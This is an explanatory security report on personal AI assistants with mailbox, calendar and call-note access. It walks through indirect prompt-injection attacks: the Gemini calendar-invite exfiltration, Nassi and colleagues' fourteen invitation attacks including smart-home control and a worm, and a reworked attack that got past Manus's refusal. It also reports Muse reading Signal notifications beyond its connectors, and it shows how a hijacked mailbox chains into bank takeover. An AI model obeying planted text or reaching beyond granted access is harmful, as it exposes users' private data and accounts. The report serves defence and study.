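# Security of personal AI assistants with access to email, calendars and call notes

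## How a personal assistant works and who might attack it

A personal AI assistant reads a person's accounts, such as a mailbox, a calendar and notes from past calls, and can act in them, often without asking each time. It drafts replies, books travel, prepares its user for meetings and keeps notes on what it learns. It is built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software connected to the model fetches data and sends messages. The security problem starts with the mailbox, because anyone who knows the address can send text to a system that also holds private data and can send messages in the user's name.

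These assistants reached a mass public in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse on September 8 and said on its October 21 earnings call that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up, a quarter of whom used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). OpenAI released its competing agents, Dots, in late September to subscribers paying $100 a month. On December 2 it opened them to its $20 plan and to users in Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Anthropic's Claude links to outside services such as Gmail, and since October 21 the company has offered some paying US subscribers a preview of a more proactive version (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Duet*). Google builds Gemini into Gmail and the rest of Workspace, and Microsoft builds Copilot into Outlook and Teams, so in both cases the company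 behind the assistant often runs the mailbox too. OpenClaw, by contrast, is software that people install and run on their own machines.

### One request from start to finish

When a user types "prepare me for tomorrow's meetings", the software first assembles a block of text for the model. It contains the provider's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, some notes from long-term memory (what the assistant wrote down in earlier sessions) and the request itself. A tool is an action that the software can perform, such as searching mail or opening a web page. The model cannot perform these actions itself and can only write a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool and gives the details, in this case a request to list the calendar events for tomorrow's date. The software detects the tool call, queries the calendar service, adds the result to the end of the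 text and sends the longer text back to the model.

For example, the calendar might show a 10 o'clock call with a supplier about a late delivery. The invitation includes the supplier's email address, so the model writes another tool call to fetch recent mail from that address, which returns eight messages. One mentions a call in October, so the model fetches the notes of that call, which a transcription service made from whatever the participants said. It may then open the supplier's website to look for news. Each step adds to the text, and the model uses all of it to write the next piece. When the model writes an ordinary answer instead of a tool call, the loop stops and the user receives the answer as a briefing.

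The work often continues after the briefing. The model may propose an email asking the supplier for a firm date, and most products then show an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm before the action goes ahead. Muse checks with its user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). In the sample conversation on the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, Duet reads up on the six partners of an investment firm before a Thursday meeting, drafts answers to their likely questions from the user's own figures, writes an email with a link to the company's document store, and asks whether to send it.

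Finally, the assistant may save a line to its long-term memory, such as "supplier promised delivery by the 14th". That line can appear in the opening block of text weeks later, when the user has forgotten where it came from.

In this example the user wrote one sentence. The supplier wrote the invitation and much of the email, said half of what is in the call notes, and owns the website. The supplier's text provided facts for the briefing and also influenced what the model read. The model searched for mail using an address in the invitation, and chose which call notes to open based on a passing remark in a message. This is normal behavior, because the assistant needs to let what it reads guide its next step to do this job, but attackers exploit that dependence.

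### Connectors, scopes and access tokens

The mail search worked because the user had already connected the mailbox. A connector lets an assistant read or act in an outside service, and Anthropic advertises more than 6,000 connectors and plugins for Duet alone. Many connectors rely on OAuth, an open standard that lets a person give one service limited access to an account at another. The user clicks "connect", signs in on the mail provider's own page, and sees a list of the permissions the assistant would have. If the user agrees, the mail provider issues an access token, a long string of characters that the assistant's software attaches to every later request.

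The assistant never receives the password this way. The access token typically expires within about an hour, but the software usually also holds a refresh token, a longer-lived string it can use to get new access tokens for months unless the user withdraws permission. In the common form of the scheme, anyone who holds a valid access token can use it without the password or a code from the user's phone.

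The permission scope is the list of things the user agreed to let the connector do. Gmail has separate scopes for reading and sending mail, and Meta gives Muse users the same choice. Scope is a hard limit because the mail provider enforces it outside the model. If the token covers only reading, nothing written in an email can make that connector send a message.

Gmail's reading scope is also a crude limit because it covers the whole mailbox, while an assistant needs perhaps a dozen messages to prepare tomorrow's briefing. The mail provider sees only a valid token on a permitted request, so it can't tell whether the user or a stranger's email prompted the tool call.

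Some assistants also use their own browser, logged in to websites as the user. These logins often have no scopes to limit them, so the assistant can do nearly everything the user could on the site. Meta stores the passwords so that Muse can use them but not see them. This protects the passwords, but it does not by itself stop a misled assistant from using a login for the wrong purpose.

Joe Sullivan, a former chief security officer of Facebook, advises early adopters to give an agent narrow access at first and widen it as trust grows. He booked a rental car through an agent without giving it access to the rental company account. This advice has limits. An agent that tidies an inbox needs access to that inbox, and Sullivan also pointed out in The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) that the access that makes these agents productive also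 endangers their users.

### Commands and data in one stream

Well-built conventional software keeps commands separate from data. A web shop looking up a customer can first send its database a command with a placeholder for the name. The database then treats whatever fills the placeholder as a name, even if someone typed a command there. A language model lacks this separation because it receives the provider's instructions, the user's request, the invitation and the eight emails as one sequence of word fragments, and generates its response from the whole sequence.

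Providers insert markers that show where a tool result begins and ends, and train their models to give those results less authority. OpenAI calls its research on this Instruction Hierarchy. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes it as work towards models that can distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones, and calls the underlying problem hard and open. The markers are part of the same sequence as the text they mark. Training makes a model likely to follow them, but nothing inside the model guarantees that it will.

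Information is hard to separate from instructions. If the supplier writes "could you send me the signed order before the call?", that is an instruction from a third party, but a good assistant should mention it in the briefing and perhaps draft the reply. So developers cannot simply train a model to ignore every request it finds in an email; it has to act on the requests its user would want handled and ignore the others.

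In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the assistant reads, so that the assistant follows the attacker instead of the user. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never types anything to the assistant. In a mild example from OpenAI, a user asks an AI system to research apartments by certain criteria, and whoever posted one of the listings has planted text in it to make the system choose that listing regardless of what the user wants. If the attack works, the system recommends a worse apartment, and the user quite possibly never finds out.

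Another example on the same page has the same structure but a worse result. The user asks an agent to answer the overnight email, and one of the emails misleads the agent into finding bank statements in the mailbox and sharing them with the sender.

### Assistants that start on their own

If an assistant works only on request, an attacker has to wait for the user to ask for something that leads the assistant to the planted text. The user is then quite likely to be at the screen when the odd behaviour starts.

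That was still the normal arrangement in July 2025, when OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent. Isa Fulford, who worked on the agent, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* that the user still initiated every task, and that future agents should do things unasked. ChatGPT Pulse moved in that direction later that year. Users could link Gmail and Google Calendar, both off by default, and get a rundown of the next day's meetings, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT Pulse delivers daily personalized research*. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, OpenAI's Fidji Simo expected each additional data stream a user connects to give the assistant more actions to take. Many such streams also give outsiders another place to write text that the assistant may read.

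The 2026 products run more or less continuously. Meta says Muse makes suggestions unprompted and keeps working after its user closes the app. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as "always-on agents that take on ongoing responsibility", and each one has its own computer. Duet briefs its user every morning, and in Anthropic's sample conversation the slides for the investor meeting are time-stamped 5:48 AM.

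If an assistant processes new mail by itself, an attacker no longer has to do most of the waiting, because the arrival of a message is enough to start the loop and the sender chooses when that happens. In 2025 OpenAI warned users that a broad instruction such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the model, and recommended specific requests. An always-on assistant works much as if it always had that broad instruction.

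Approval prompts reduce some of the risk because the assistant must ask the user before it sends an email or makes a payment. But the assistant generally searches, reads and takes notes before that point with nobody watching. Muse keeps a full record of its actions, which helps only if the user reads it.

### The attackers

People who might want to misuse an assistant differ mainly in what they have to control before they can start.

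| Attacker | What the attacker must control | What the attacker typically wants |
|---|---|---|
| Sender of an email or invitation | An email account, and knowledge of the user's address | Private data, logins, or an action in the user's name |
| Owner of a web page | A page the assistant will open, or a comment on one | A purchase or recommendation, or data the assistant has at hand |
| Operator of malware | Code running on the user's phone or computer | Access tokens, saved logins, the assistant's stored notes |
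| Intruder at the provider | Part of the provider's own systems | Tokens and data of many users at once |
| Insider | A job with access to those systems | Data on a particular person, or data to sell |
| Authority with a legal demand | Legal power over the provider or the user | A record of someone's messages, plans and actions |

An attacker needs little more than the ability to send an email. On October 1, 2026, Salt Labs, the research team of the security company Salt Security, published an experiment with an agent called Manus. The researchers emailed a test Gmail account that they had linked to the agent. Manus refused a plain version of the attack, but a reworked version succeeded, and the researchers obtained the credentials for the account's Gmail and Google Drive, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Personal Agents* (2026). The experiment is evidence that the attack is possible, but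 little evidence of how common it is, because it involved one product and a test account, and Salt Security has a business interest in the subject. In November 2025, before Muse and Dots existed, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale, though it expected them to put serious effort into it.

An attacker who uses a web page has to wait until an assistant visits it, but may not need to own the page, since a comment or review on someone else's site can carry the attacker's text. The motive can be purely commercial, because a seller who influences the assistant's choice of product can make money without stealing anything. Osmonbekov reports that shopping is the most common use of Muse, with an average purchase of over $200.

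Malware can attack an assistant without fooling the model. On a machine that runs OpenClaw, it may be able to copy tokens and memory files from the disk, and with a cloud assistant it can take over the user's open session. An intruder at the provider stands to gain the most, because the provider may hold tokens for every customer who has connected an account.

How much an insider or a court order can expose depends on whether the provider can read the data it stores. Meta has announced a version of Muse, due later in 2026, that encrypts the user's data and conversations with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This implies that Meta can access them in the version it launched in September. Muse's record of everything it has done is kept for the user's benefit, but it would also interest an investigator.

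Malware, break-ins, insiders and legal demands threatened mailboxes long before people connected assistants to them. The defenses, however well they work, are still device security, encryption, limits on staff access and the courts. An assistant increases the potential harm by gathering more data in one place, but it doesn't change how these attackers gain access.

What follows deals mainly with senders and page owners, because the assistant gives them a new way in. A hostile email used to work only if a person fell for it or the mail program had a bug. Now it can work if the assistant merely reads it. Sending another email costs almost nothing, and passwords and encryption keys do not block the attack, because the assistant opens the message with access that the user gave it. The categories of attacker can also overlap. After a single successful email, researchers at Salt Labs held the kind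 of credentials that a malware operator would otherwise have had to steal from the user's device.

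## What data an attacker could reach

An attacker who misleads an assistant can reach whatever the assistant can fetch through its connectors, such as messages, calendar entries and call notes. This is the direct reach. Some of those messages also give access to other accounts, for example through a link that sets a new password at an online shop. Those accounts are the derived reach. Reachable data includes both, but the list of connectors in an assistant's settings shows only the direct reach.

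### Email

A mailbox that someone has used for ten years holds leases, invoices, letters from clinics, drafts from lawyers, and receipts that show a home address and the last digits of a card. Few people delete any of it. Documents that look unimportant can be valuable to an attacker when combined. For example, a utility bill and a scanned passport are roughly what a bank asks a new customer for.

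Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an attack on Superhuman AI, an assistant built into an email program. When the user made an ordinary request for a summary of recent mail, a single hostile email made the assistant send the attacker content from dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones. The company treated the flaw as urgent and fixed it.

An assistant with access to a mailbox can read the password reset links and sign-in codes sent there, which could let an attacker into the user's other accounts. When someone clicks "forgot password" on a website, the site emails a link to the address on file, and whoever opens the link chooses the new password. Anyone who knows the address can request the link, and the site cannot check who reads the message. *Personal Information Leakage During Password Recovery of Internet Services* (2016) found that access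 to the linked email account or phone number could be enough to take over a PayPal account. *Web password recovery* (2018) listed ways a reset email can reach the wrong person, including forwarding and malware on the user's device.

Password reset links and codes usually expire within minutes or hours, so old ones in an archive are useless to an attacker, who needs the assistant to pass on a message that has just arrived. An assistant that processes new mail around the clock is much better suited to this than one that waits for a request.

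An attacker can also use the email archive to learn which accounts to try, because welcome messages, receipts and security alerts name the services a person uses. *Automated Mining of User Account Access Graphs*, a thesis from ETH Zurich, proposes building a map of someone's accounts from sources that include their email archive. The map is meant to help the owner find weak spots, but an attacker with the same archive could build much the same map.

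### Calendars

A calendar shows where its owner will be, and therefore when their home may be empty. An entry that reads "oncology, 9:15" reveals a medical fact even without access to medical records. Recurring entries show habits, such as a weekly therapy session or a Thursday school pick-up.

Most calendar entries contain the names and addresses of everyone invited, the link to the video call, and often links to documents for the meeting. An attacker who knows that a user has a call with a supplier at 10 o'clock can impersonate the supplier in a believable message at 9:50. A calendar can therefore help an attacker even if nothing in it looks secret, though it usually gives access to fewer accounts than a mailbox does.

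### Call notes

People say things on calls that they would not put in an email. They complain about a colleague, mention a salary, or read out a password because that is quicker than finding a safe way to send it. Note-taking services turn all of this into text. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that text is cheaper to store than video and much easier to search (Bussewitz, 2026, *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*). An attacker who gets hold of an assistant's search tool benefits from this too. The services are also becoming accessible to assistants. Newton, a technology journalist, notes that Granola lets users give AI agents access to their conversations through connectors.

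Granola takes its audio directly from the user's computer, so no extra participant appears in the call. Roth reported in *PSA* (The Verge, April 2026) that anyone with the link to a note could view it by default, although the company described notes as "private by default". When she opened one of her own notes in a private browser window without signing in, she could see who owned it and when it was created, and clicking on a bullet point showed a quotation from the transcript.

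Granola's co-founder Sam Stephenson replied that a link exists only once a user chooses to share a note, that search engines cannot find it, and that only people with whom the user has explicitly shared the note can open the full transcript. This narrows the problem considerably, because an outsider must first get hold of a link. But people send links by email and paste them into calendar invitations, both of which an assistant reads. Users can choose a stricter default, but on the Free and Business plans it applies only to notes created afterwards, according to Granola's *Sharing controls*. Older notes keep their old setting until someone changes them one by one.

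Granola stores notes and transcripts but no audio. By default, it may use anonymized data to improve its own models, except for customers on its Enterprise plan. Otter sends a visible bot into the meeting. *AI Note-Taking Tools, Silent Recording, and the Consent Problem* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, describes how Otter spreads after one employee grants it access. It links to that employee's calendar, mail and chat, joins every meeting, even those the employee declined, and emails notes to attendees in a way that prompts them to connect it too. If an administrator later withdraws the access, Otter stops collecting new data but keeps what it already captured.

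Many note-takers also create a voiceprint, a set of measurements of a speaker's voice, to tell participants apart. Some banks use voiceprints to verify customers on the phone. Chris Pluymers, a lawyer whom Bussewitz interviewed, warns that criminals who obtained a person's vocal signature could use it to take over accounts. A recording would probably be more useful to a thief than a voiceprint, because software can use it to imitate the voice. In either case, the victim can't change their voice as they would a password. Illinois law requires written notice and informed consent before a company collects voiceprints, and lawsuits there accuse Fireflies, another note-taking service, of creating them for participants who never agreed.

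### People who never chose the assistant

Otter faces the most advanced of the consent cases. The first complaint, filed in August 2025, alleged that the software does not by default ask attendees for permission to record (Michigan Public, 2025). Three more suits followed within weeks, and the court combined all four. The plaintiffs had attended meetings but had no Otter accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls*.

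In August 2026 Judge Eumi K. Lee let the main wiretapping and biometric claims against Otter.ai go ahead. Lee held that recording, transcribing and keeping private conversations without consent could plausibly count as an injury, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026). Otter had argued that it merely serves the account holder, but the court was not persuaded at this stage because the complaint plausibly alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them for its own products, according to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026). Lee dismissed the claim of unauthorized computer access and found that several plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). A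 ruling of this kind tests whether the allegations, which have not yet been proved, would be unlawful if true.

In a suit over Gemini in Gmail, the plaintiffs alleged that Google had switched on features that could analyze their private messages. The court dismissed the complaint in July 2026 because they had not identified any personal information that Gemini actually accessed or any concrete harm, according to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026). At least in this case, alleging that the assistant could reach private data was not enough to avoid dismissal. The plaintiffs have since amended the complaint.

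These suits concern what the companies themselves do with people's words, but the people suing would also have little protection if an outside attacker took those words. Bleicher and Landis point out that participants without a Granola account cannot opt out of having meeting data used for training, because only the customer can. They may not see the notes either, since attendees get them only if the user shares a link or puts the note in a team folder, according to Granola's *Sharing notes*. If an attacker copied those notes through the user's assistant, most of the people quoted would have no reason to suspect the notes existed.

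People also use listening apps outside the office, in bars and on dates, according to a Wall Street Journal story quoted in *People are transcribing your conversations without asking. That puts you at risk*, which calls the resulting transcripts "a subpoena honeypot". Courts have already ordered people to hand over similar material. In February, Bussewitz reports, a federal judge in New York made a criminal defendant give prosecutors documents written for the defense lawyers, because the defendant had already shared them with Anthropic's Claude.

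### Long-term memory and stored logins

The assistant's long-term memory saves an attacker much of the work of sorting through a copied mailbox. The memory might contain lines such as "wants to leave her job by March" or "father's surgery on the 12th", each condensed from several messages and a call. These lines may well remain after the user deletes the original email or disconnects the mailbox.

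In a test of Meta's Muse published on November 20, 2026, researchers at the security company NebuSec obtained its chat history and saved memories, according to Antipov (2026) in *ИИ больше нельзя верить*, a report on the Russian site SecurityLab. They exploited further software flaws to take full control of the virtual machine, the simulated computer that Meta runs for each user. This gave them access to the protected store of credentials, which an attacker could potentially have used to reach the connected services. They could not reach other customers' machines from there. The researchers said Meta had fixed the flaws by the time of publication, and there is no evidence that anyone used them against real users.

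Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them. This protects users if an attacker only manipulates the model, but it offers much less protection if the attacker takes over the machine that stores the passwords. The attacker could then directly reach every login the user has saved, including those for services the assistant has not opened in months.

### From one account to the next

An attacker's derived reach depends on which accounts open which others. Hammann and several colleagues developed the account access graph in 2019 to map these links. Each account, device or password is a point in the graph, and an arrow from A to B means that access to A is enough to open B. If an account requires two things at once, such as a password and a code from a phone, the graph marks their arrows as belonging together. Otherwise any one arrow is enough, as when an account accepts either a password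 or a reset link. In *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (2022), Hammann, Crabb and colleagues used the graph to interview 20 people about their accounts.

Alternative ways to log in make an account weaker, because an attacker needs only the easiest one. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) scores the security of a login that requires several things together by the hardest one to obtain, and that of a login that accepts any one of several things by the easiest.

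Hammann and colleagues say an account has a "backdoor" if a given attacker can enter it through a recovery method but not through the normal login. A 30-character password doesn't protect an account if the reset link goes to a mailbox the attacker can read. If someone uses one account to sign in to others, a backdoor into that account also gives the attacker a backdoor into the others.

An attacker may also be able to use personal information from one account to get into another. *SMS Goes Nuclear* (2021) treats details such as an ID number, a card number or the name of an acquaintance as possible credentials. An attacker could therefore use a scanned document or a passing remark, as well as a reset link, to reach another account.

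We can use these arrows to calculate which data the attacker can reach. Let R₀ be the set of accounts the attacker can read at the start. R₁ is R₀ plus every account the attacker can open using the accounts in R₀, R₂ is R₁ plus every account they can open using the accounts in R₁, and so on until a round adds nothing. Reachable data is the content of all the accounts in the final set. The derived reach is the content of the accounts that were not in R₀.

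### A worked example

Petra is a fictional freelance translator with eight accounts: a mailbox, a calendar, call notes, a document folder, a shop, a mobile carrier, a payment service and a bank. Her passwords are strong and all different. The arrows between her accounts are as follows.

| Access to | opens | because |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Shop | the shop emails a reset link |
| Mailbox | Mobile carrier | the carrier emails a reset link |
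| Mailbox | Call notes | the service emails a sign-in link |
| Mailbox | Call notes | the invitation to a weekly call contains a link to its notes that anyone can open |
| Calendar | Call notes | the calendar entry contains the same link |
| Call notes | Document folder | Petra read out the folder's password in the weekly call |
| Mailbox and mobile carrier | Payment service | a reset needs an emailed link and a texted code |
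| Document folder and mobile carrier | Bank | the bank restores access with passport details, which are in the folder, and a texted code |

Access to Petra's carrier account exposes so much because anyone logged in to it can move her phone number to another SIM card and receive her text messages. The link in the invitation gives access only to the notes of the weekly call, while the sign-in link gives access to all the call notes. The count below treats either link as access to the call notes.

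Suppose first that an attacker can read all of Petra's mail, including messages as they arrive. In the first round, the attacker uses the mailbox to get into the shop, the carrier and the call notes. In the second, the mailbox and the carrier together give access to the payment service, and the call notes give access to the document folder. In the third, the folder and the carrier together give access to the bank. Starting from one connector, the attacker has reached six more accounts. Only the calendar remains closed, but the attacker can still see most invitations because they pass through the mailbox.

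If software removes password-reset messages, sign-in links and codes before the assistant sees the mail, the attacker can no longer reach the accounts with the shop, the carrier, the payment service and the bank. The attacker can still get from the invitation to the notes of the weekly call, and from there to the document folder with the passport in it. An attacker who starts with only the calendar can reach the same notes and folder.

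| Starting point | Further accounts the attacker can open |
|---|---|
| All mail | Call notes, document folder, shop, mobile carrier, payment service, bank |
| Mail without reset messages, sign-in links and codes | Call notes (weekly call only), document folder |
| Calendar only | Call notes (weekly call only), document folder |

Deleting each arrow in turn and recounting the accounts an attacker with full mail access could reach shows that the arrow from the mailbox to the mobile carrier matters most. Without it, the attacker loses the carrier, the payment service and the bank, and can reach three accounts instead of six. Deleting the arrow from the call notes to the folder protects two accounts, the folder and the bank. Deleting the arrow to the shop, the payment service or the bank protects only that account. Deleting any one of the three arrows to the call notes protects nothing, because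 the attacker can still reach them through the mailbox. This count treats the shop and the bank as equal, but weighting the accounts by money would put the same arrow first, probably by a wider margin.

Petra never connected her carrier to the assistant and has no reason to think of it as part of the assistant's security. The fix is a setting at the carrier, such as requiring a PIN as well as the emailed link, and it would help just as much against a thief who stole her email some other way. For the other two starting points, the fix is to make the notes of the weekly call private, so that an attacker could get no further from either one.

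Real setups are larger. In the study by Hammann and colleagues, the 20 participants' graphs had between 30 and 59 points, even though the interviewers did not try to record every account. Eighteen participants used text messages as a second factor or a recovery method for at least one account. Seven had loops, such as two mailboxes that were each other's recovery address, so an attacker who got into one could get into both. The participants were aged 19 to 40, many of them probably students, and were interviewed in early 2020, so the exact figures may not carry over to the average Muse user. Passkeys have since replaced some passwords, but recovery by email and text message is still very common.

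The graph also shows the links between accounts at only one moment, and an attacker can change them along the way. Once inside the carrier account, the attacker could replace Petra's recovery address and lock her out. *Tactics for Account Access Graphs* (Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues) extends the method to cover such changes. Criminals do exploit these links, and *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* (Radomirović, 2025) mentions attacks ranging from account takeover to cryptocurrency theft. It is a fairly safe inference that they would follow the same chains from a misled assistant, since the later steps are the same however the attacker got into the mail.

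### Access beyond the listed connectors

In 14 of the 20 setups that Hammann and colleagues studied, the access point that led to the most others was a phone, tablet or computer. Petra's example began with her mailbox because she had connected it to the assistant. Some assistants also run on the user's devices, and the data they can read there may not appear in any list of connectors.

Meta's AI agent, Muse, had permission to read push notifications on Android phones by default, according to *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts. A Meta employee found the permission after Muse reminded a colleague to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The colleague had not connected Signal and did not recall anyone asking her about it.

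Reuters reproduced the access with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society. When the testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it bypassed Meta's connector tool. On an Android phone it took the text from notifications, and on a Mac it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools. *An extreme privacy violation* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the same requests failed on an iPhone.

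Signal's encryption was working as designed. It protects a message between the two phones, but the receiving phone must decrypt the text to display it. Software with permission to read the display or the notifications can read any text shown there.

Meta called the cases isolated incidents and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. According to Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, a spokesperson added that Android users must opt in to notification access and that employees have different versions of Muse from the public. The opt-in requirement is hard to reconcile with the account of the employee who found the permission switched on by default, unless the internal version differed on that point. The two accounts could both be true if a user tapped "allow" during setup without realizing that the permission covered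 Signal.

Other posts in the same investigation are weaker evidence than the Signal access, which outsiders reproduced. Muse gave one employee the balances of two bank accounts during a chat about fishing weather. The employee had never shared banking details with it and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. A member of Meta's AI team said that built-in prompts push Muse to start conversations and that it appeared to be inventing the content. Ma writes that the messages "were confirmed as hallucinations", but Reuters could not establish whether Muse had made up the balances or leaked them.

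The best repair for Petra is adding a PIN at her carrier, but notification access would undo it. Suppose that her assistant reads both her mail and the notifications on her phone. Texted codes appear in those notifications unless Android hides them, as recent versions try to do. If they do appear, the attacker can get the codes without access to her carrier account. The attacker can then get into the payment service with an emailed link and a code, and into the bank with her passport details and another code. Hammann and colleagues found a similar weakness in ordinary phones. Almost half of their participants let text messages appear on the lock screen, where a thief could read the codes without unlocking the phone.

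The employee's sister chose Signal for her own reasons and may never have used Muse. Her message reached the assistant through a permission on someone else's phone, and she could not see or refuse that permission.

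## How hostile instructions arrive and stay

To misuse an assistant, an attacker has to place text in a source the assistant reads, and the assistant then has to fetch that text. Whether the assistant fetches it depends on how it searches, and some planted text never reaches the model.

### The ways in

| Route | Who can write there | Would the user see the text? | What makes the assistant read it |
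|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Usually, if they open the message, unless the sender hides it in the formatting | A question about mail, or simply the arrival of the message |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone who knows the address, unless the user restricts invitations | The title, yes; the description only if they open the event | A question about the schedule, or a morning briefing |
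| Shared document | Anyone who shares a file with the user, or can edit or comment on one | Only if they open the file and look in the right place | A search of the user's files, or a link in an invitation |
| Web page | The owner, and anyone who can post a comment, review or listing | Rarely, because the assistant opens the page for them | A research task, or a link in a message |
| Call notes | Anyone who speaks in the call, or types in its chat if the note-taker saves it | They may hear it, but few people reread a transcript | Preparation for the next meeting with the same people |

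Most email programs can send HTML, the code behind web pages. A sender can use it to include text that the recipient does not see on screen, such as a comment in the code or white letters on a white background. If the assistant's software passes the raw code to the model, the model receives the hidden text too. Whether text counts as hidden depends on how it is viewed, according to *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a classification of prompt injections by researchers at Microsoft and two universities. A comment in a page's code does not appear in the browser window, but anyone who opens the source can read it. A person can also see a line of encoded text without understanding it, while a model may decode it easily.

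Attackers often don't need to hide their instructions. In the Gemini attacks described below, researchers put them in event titles and email subjects, which are easy to see. If a user asks the assistant for the day's events instead of opening the calendar, the assistant reads the titles before the user does.

The assistant may also have less information about a sender than the mail provider does. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* that the interfaces through which assistants fetch mail typically supply the "From" line, subject and body, but leave out the technical headers that show whether the message really came from the domain in the "From" line. Even a message that passes authentication checks can come from a hijacked account or a mailing list.

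The user's settings determine when an invitation is added to the calendar. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) report in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from senders the user knows, or only after the user has responded to the invitation email. They expect most people to keep the default. The second setting still allows invitations from a jealous spouse, a boss or a former friend, and Google warns that it may reveal to senders that they are not among the user's contacts. No calendar setting stops an attacker from sending an ordinary email instead.

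A shared document can deliver hostile instructions through its file name alone, because an assistant that lists recent files reads their names without opening them. With web pages, unlike the other routes, the attacker does not need to know who the victim is. Nassi and colleagues warn, for example, that an attacker could plant text in the name of a restaurant listing to target anyone who asks an assistant where to eat nearby.

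None of the studies discussed here planted text through a call, so the risk from call notes is an inference. Transcription, and often a summary by another model, may drop or reword what was said, while chat messages would arrive intact. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues point out that each system's policy decides which sources count as trusted. Call notes sit in the user's account, so a developer could easily class them as the user's own material and trust them.

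### The Gemini calendar case

On January 19, 2026, the security company Miggo described an attack on Google's Gemini that needed only a calendar invitation. Miggo's *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* divides the attack into three phases.

The attacker first sent the target an invitation with instructions in the description field. Nothing happened at that point, and the event could sit in the calendar for weeks.

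The attack began when the user asked Gemini a routine question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. To answer, Gemini loaded the titles, times, guests and descriptions of the relevant events, including the planted text.

Gemini then summarized all the user's meetings on a particular day, including private ones, and put the summary in the description of a new calendar event. It told the user that the time slot was free. The attacker could read the summary if the user's calendar let the attacker see new events. Miggo says that many company calendars are set up that way, while SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) says "some". Google confirmed the findings and fixed the flaw.

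The user had to ask a question for the attack to work, so Miggo's claim that it required no direct user interaction is slightly overstated. But the user never clicked on anything suspicious, and the reply gave them no reason to investigate.

Google was already running a separate language model to detect malicious prompts, but the attack got past it. The planted text contained no code or strange characters. It asked for a summary of Saturday's meetings to be written into a new calendar event, which a user could reasonably request. The request was harmful because an outsider had written it and could read the result, and a filter that examines only the wording cannot detect either fact.

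### Fourteen attacks with invitations and emails

Google had dealt with a larger set of such attacks the year before. Nassi and colleagues reported them to Google on February 22, 2025, and published them that August. The researchers tested the attacks on Gemini on the web, Gemini on phones and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. In a typical demonstration, the user asked about upcoming events, and Gemini read an invitation with planted instructions in its title.

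The paper sorts 14 scenarios into five classes and rates the risk of each.

| Class | What happens | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The text affects the current conversation | Abusive replies (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | The text enters the assistant's saved notes | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | Text in the calendar misuses the calendar's own tools | Deleting or adding events (medium) |
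| Automatic agent invocation | Text in the calendar triggers a different Google service | Opening windows (critical), turning on a boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | The text launches other apps on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user over Zoom (critical), copying meeting titles (very high), copying emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical) |

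The paper's evidence for disinformation is an earlier demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Phishing and the worm are extrapolations, presented as attacks that someone could build from those the paper demonstrates.

The smart-home attacks worked even though Google had designed Gemini to prevent them. A central model plans the work and assigns tasks to specialized agents, such as those for the calendar and the home, which cannot start one another. But the calendar agent returned the planted text to the central model with its results. The text delayed the action until the user's next ordinary reply, such as a thank-you. The central model then called the home agent, which opened a window in the researchers' apartment.

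The risk ratings combine impact and likelihood, a method Nassi and colleagues adapted from a standard for car security. Impact is the worst score among financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with 3 always the easiest for the attacker. For most of the attacks, the paper's criteria give the following:

- equipment 3 (a laptop)
- expertise 2 (roughly a bachelor's degree in computing)
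- window of opportunity 3 (any time)
- knowledge 2 (the victim's email address)
- preparation 3 (less than a day)
- user interaction 2 (a common request)

The average is 2.5, which counts as "very likely" because that category starts at 2.4. The paper reports that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, although ten of the 14 threats it lists would be 71%.

Google asked for 90 days to respond and then issued a statement, which the paper reprints. Google had added more confirmation prompts for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links, and classifiers to detect planted instructions. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its working products.

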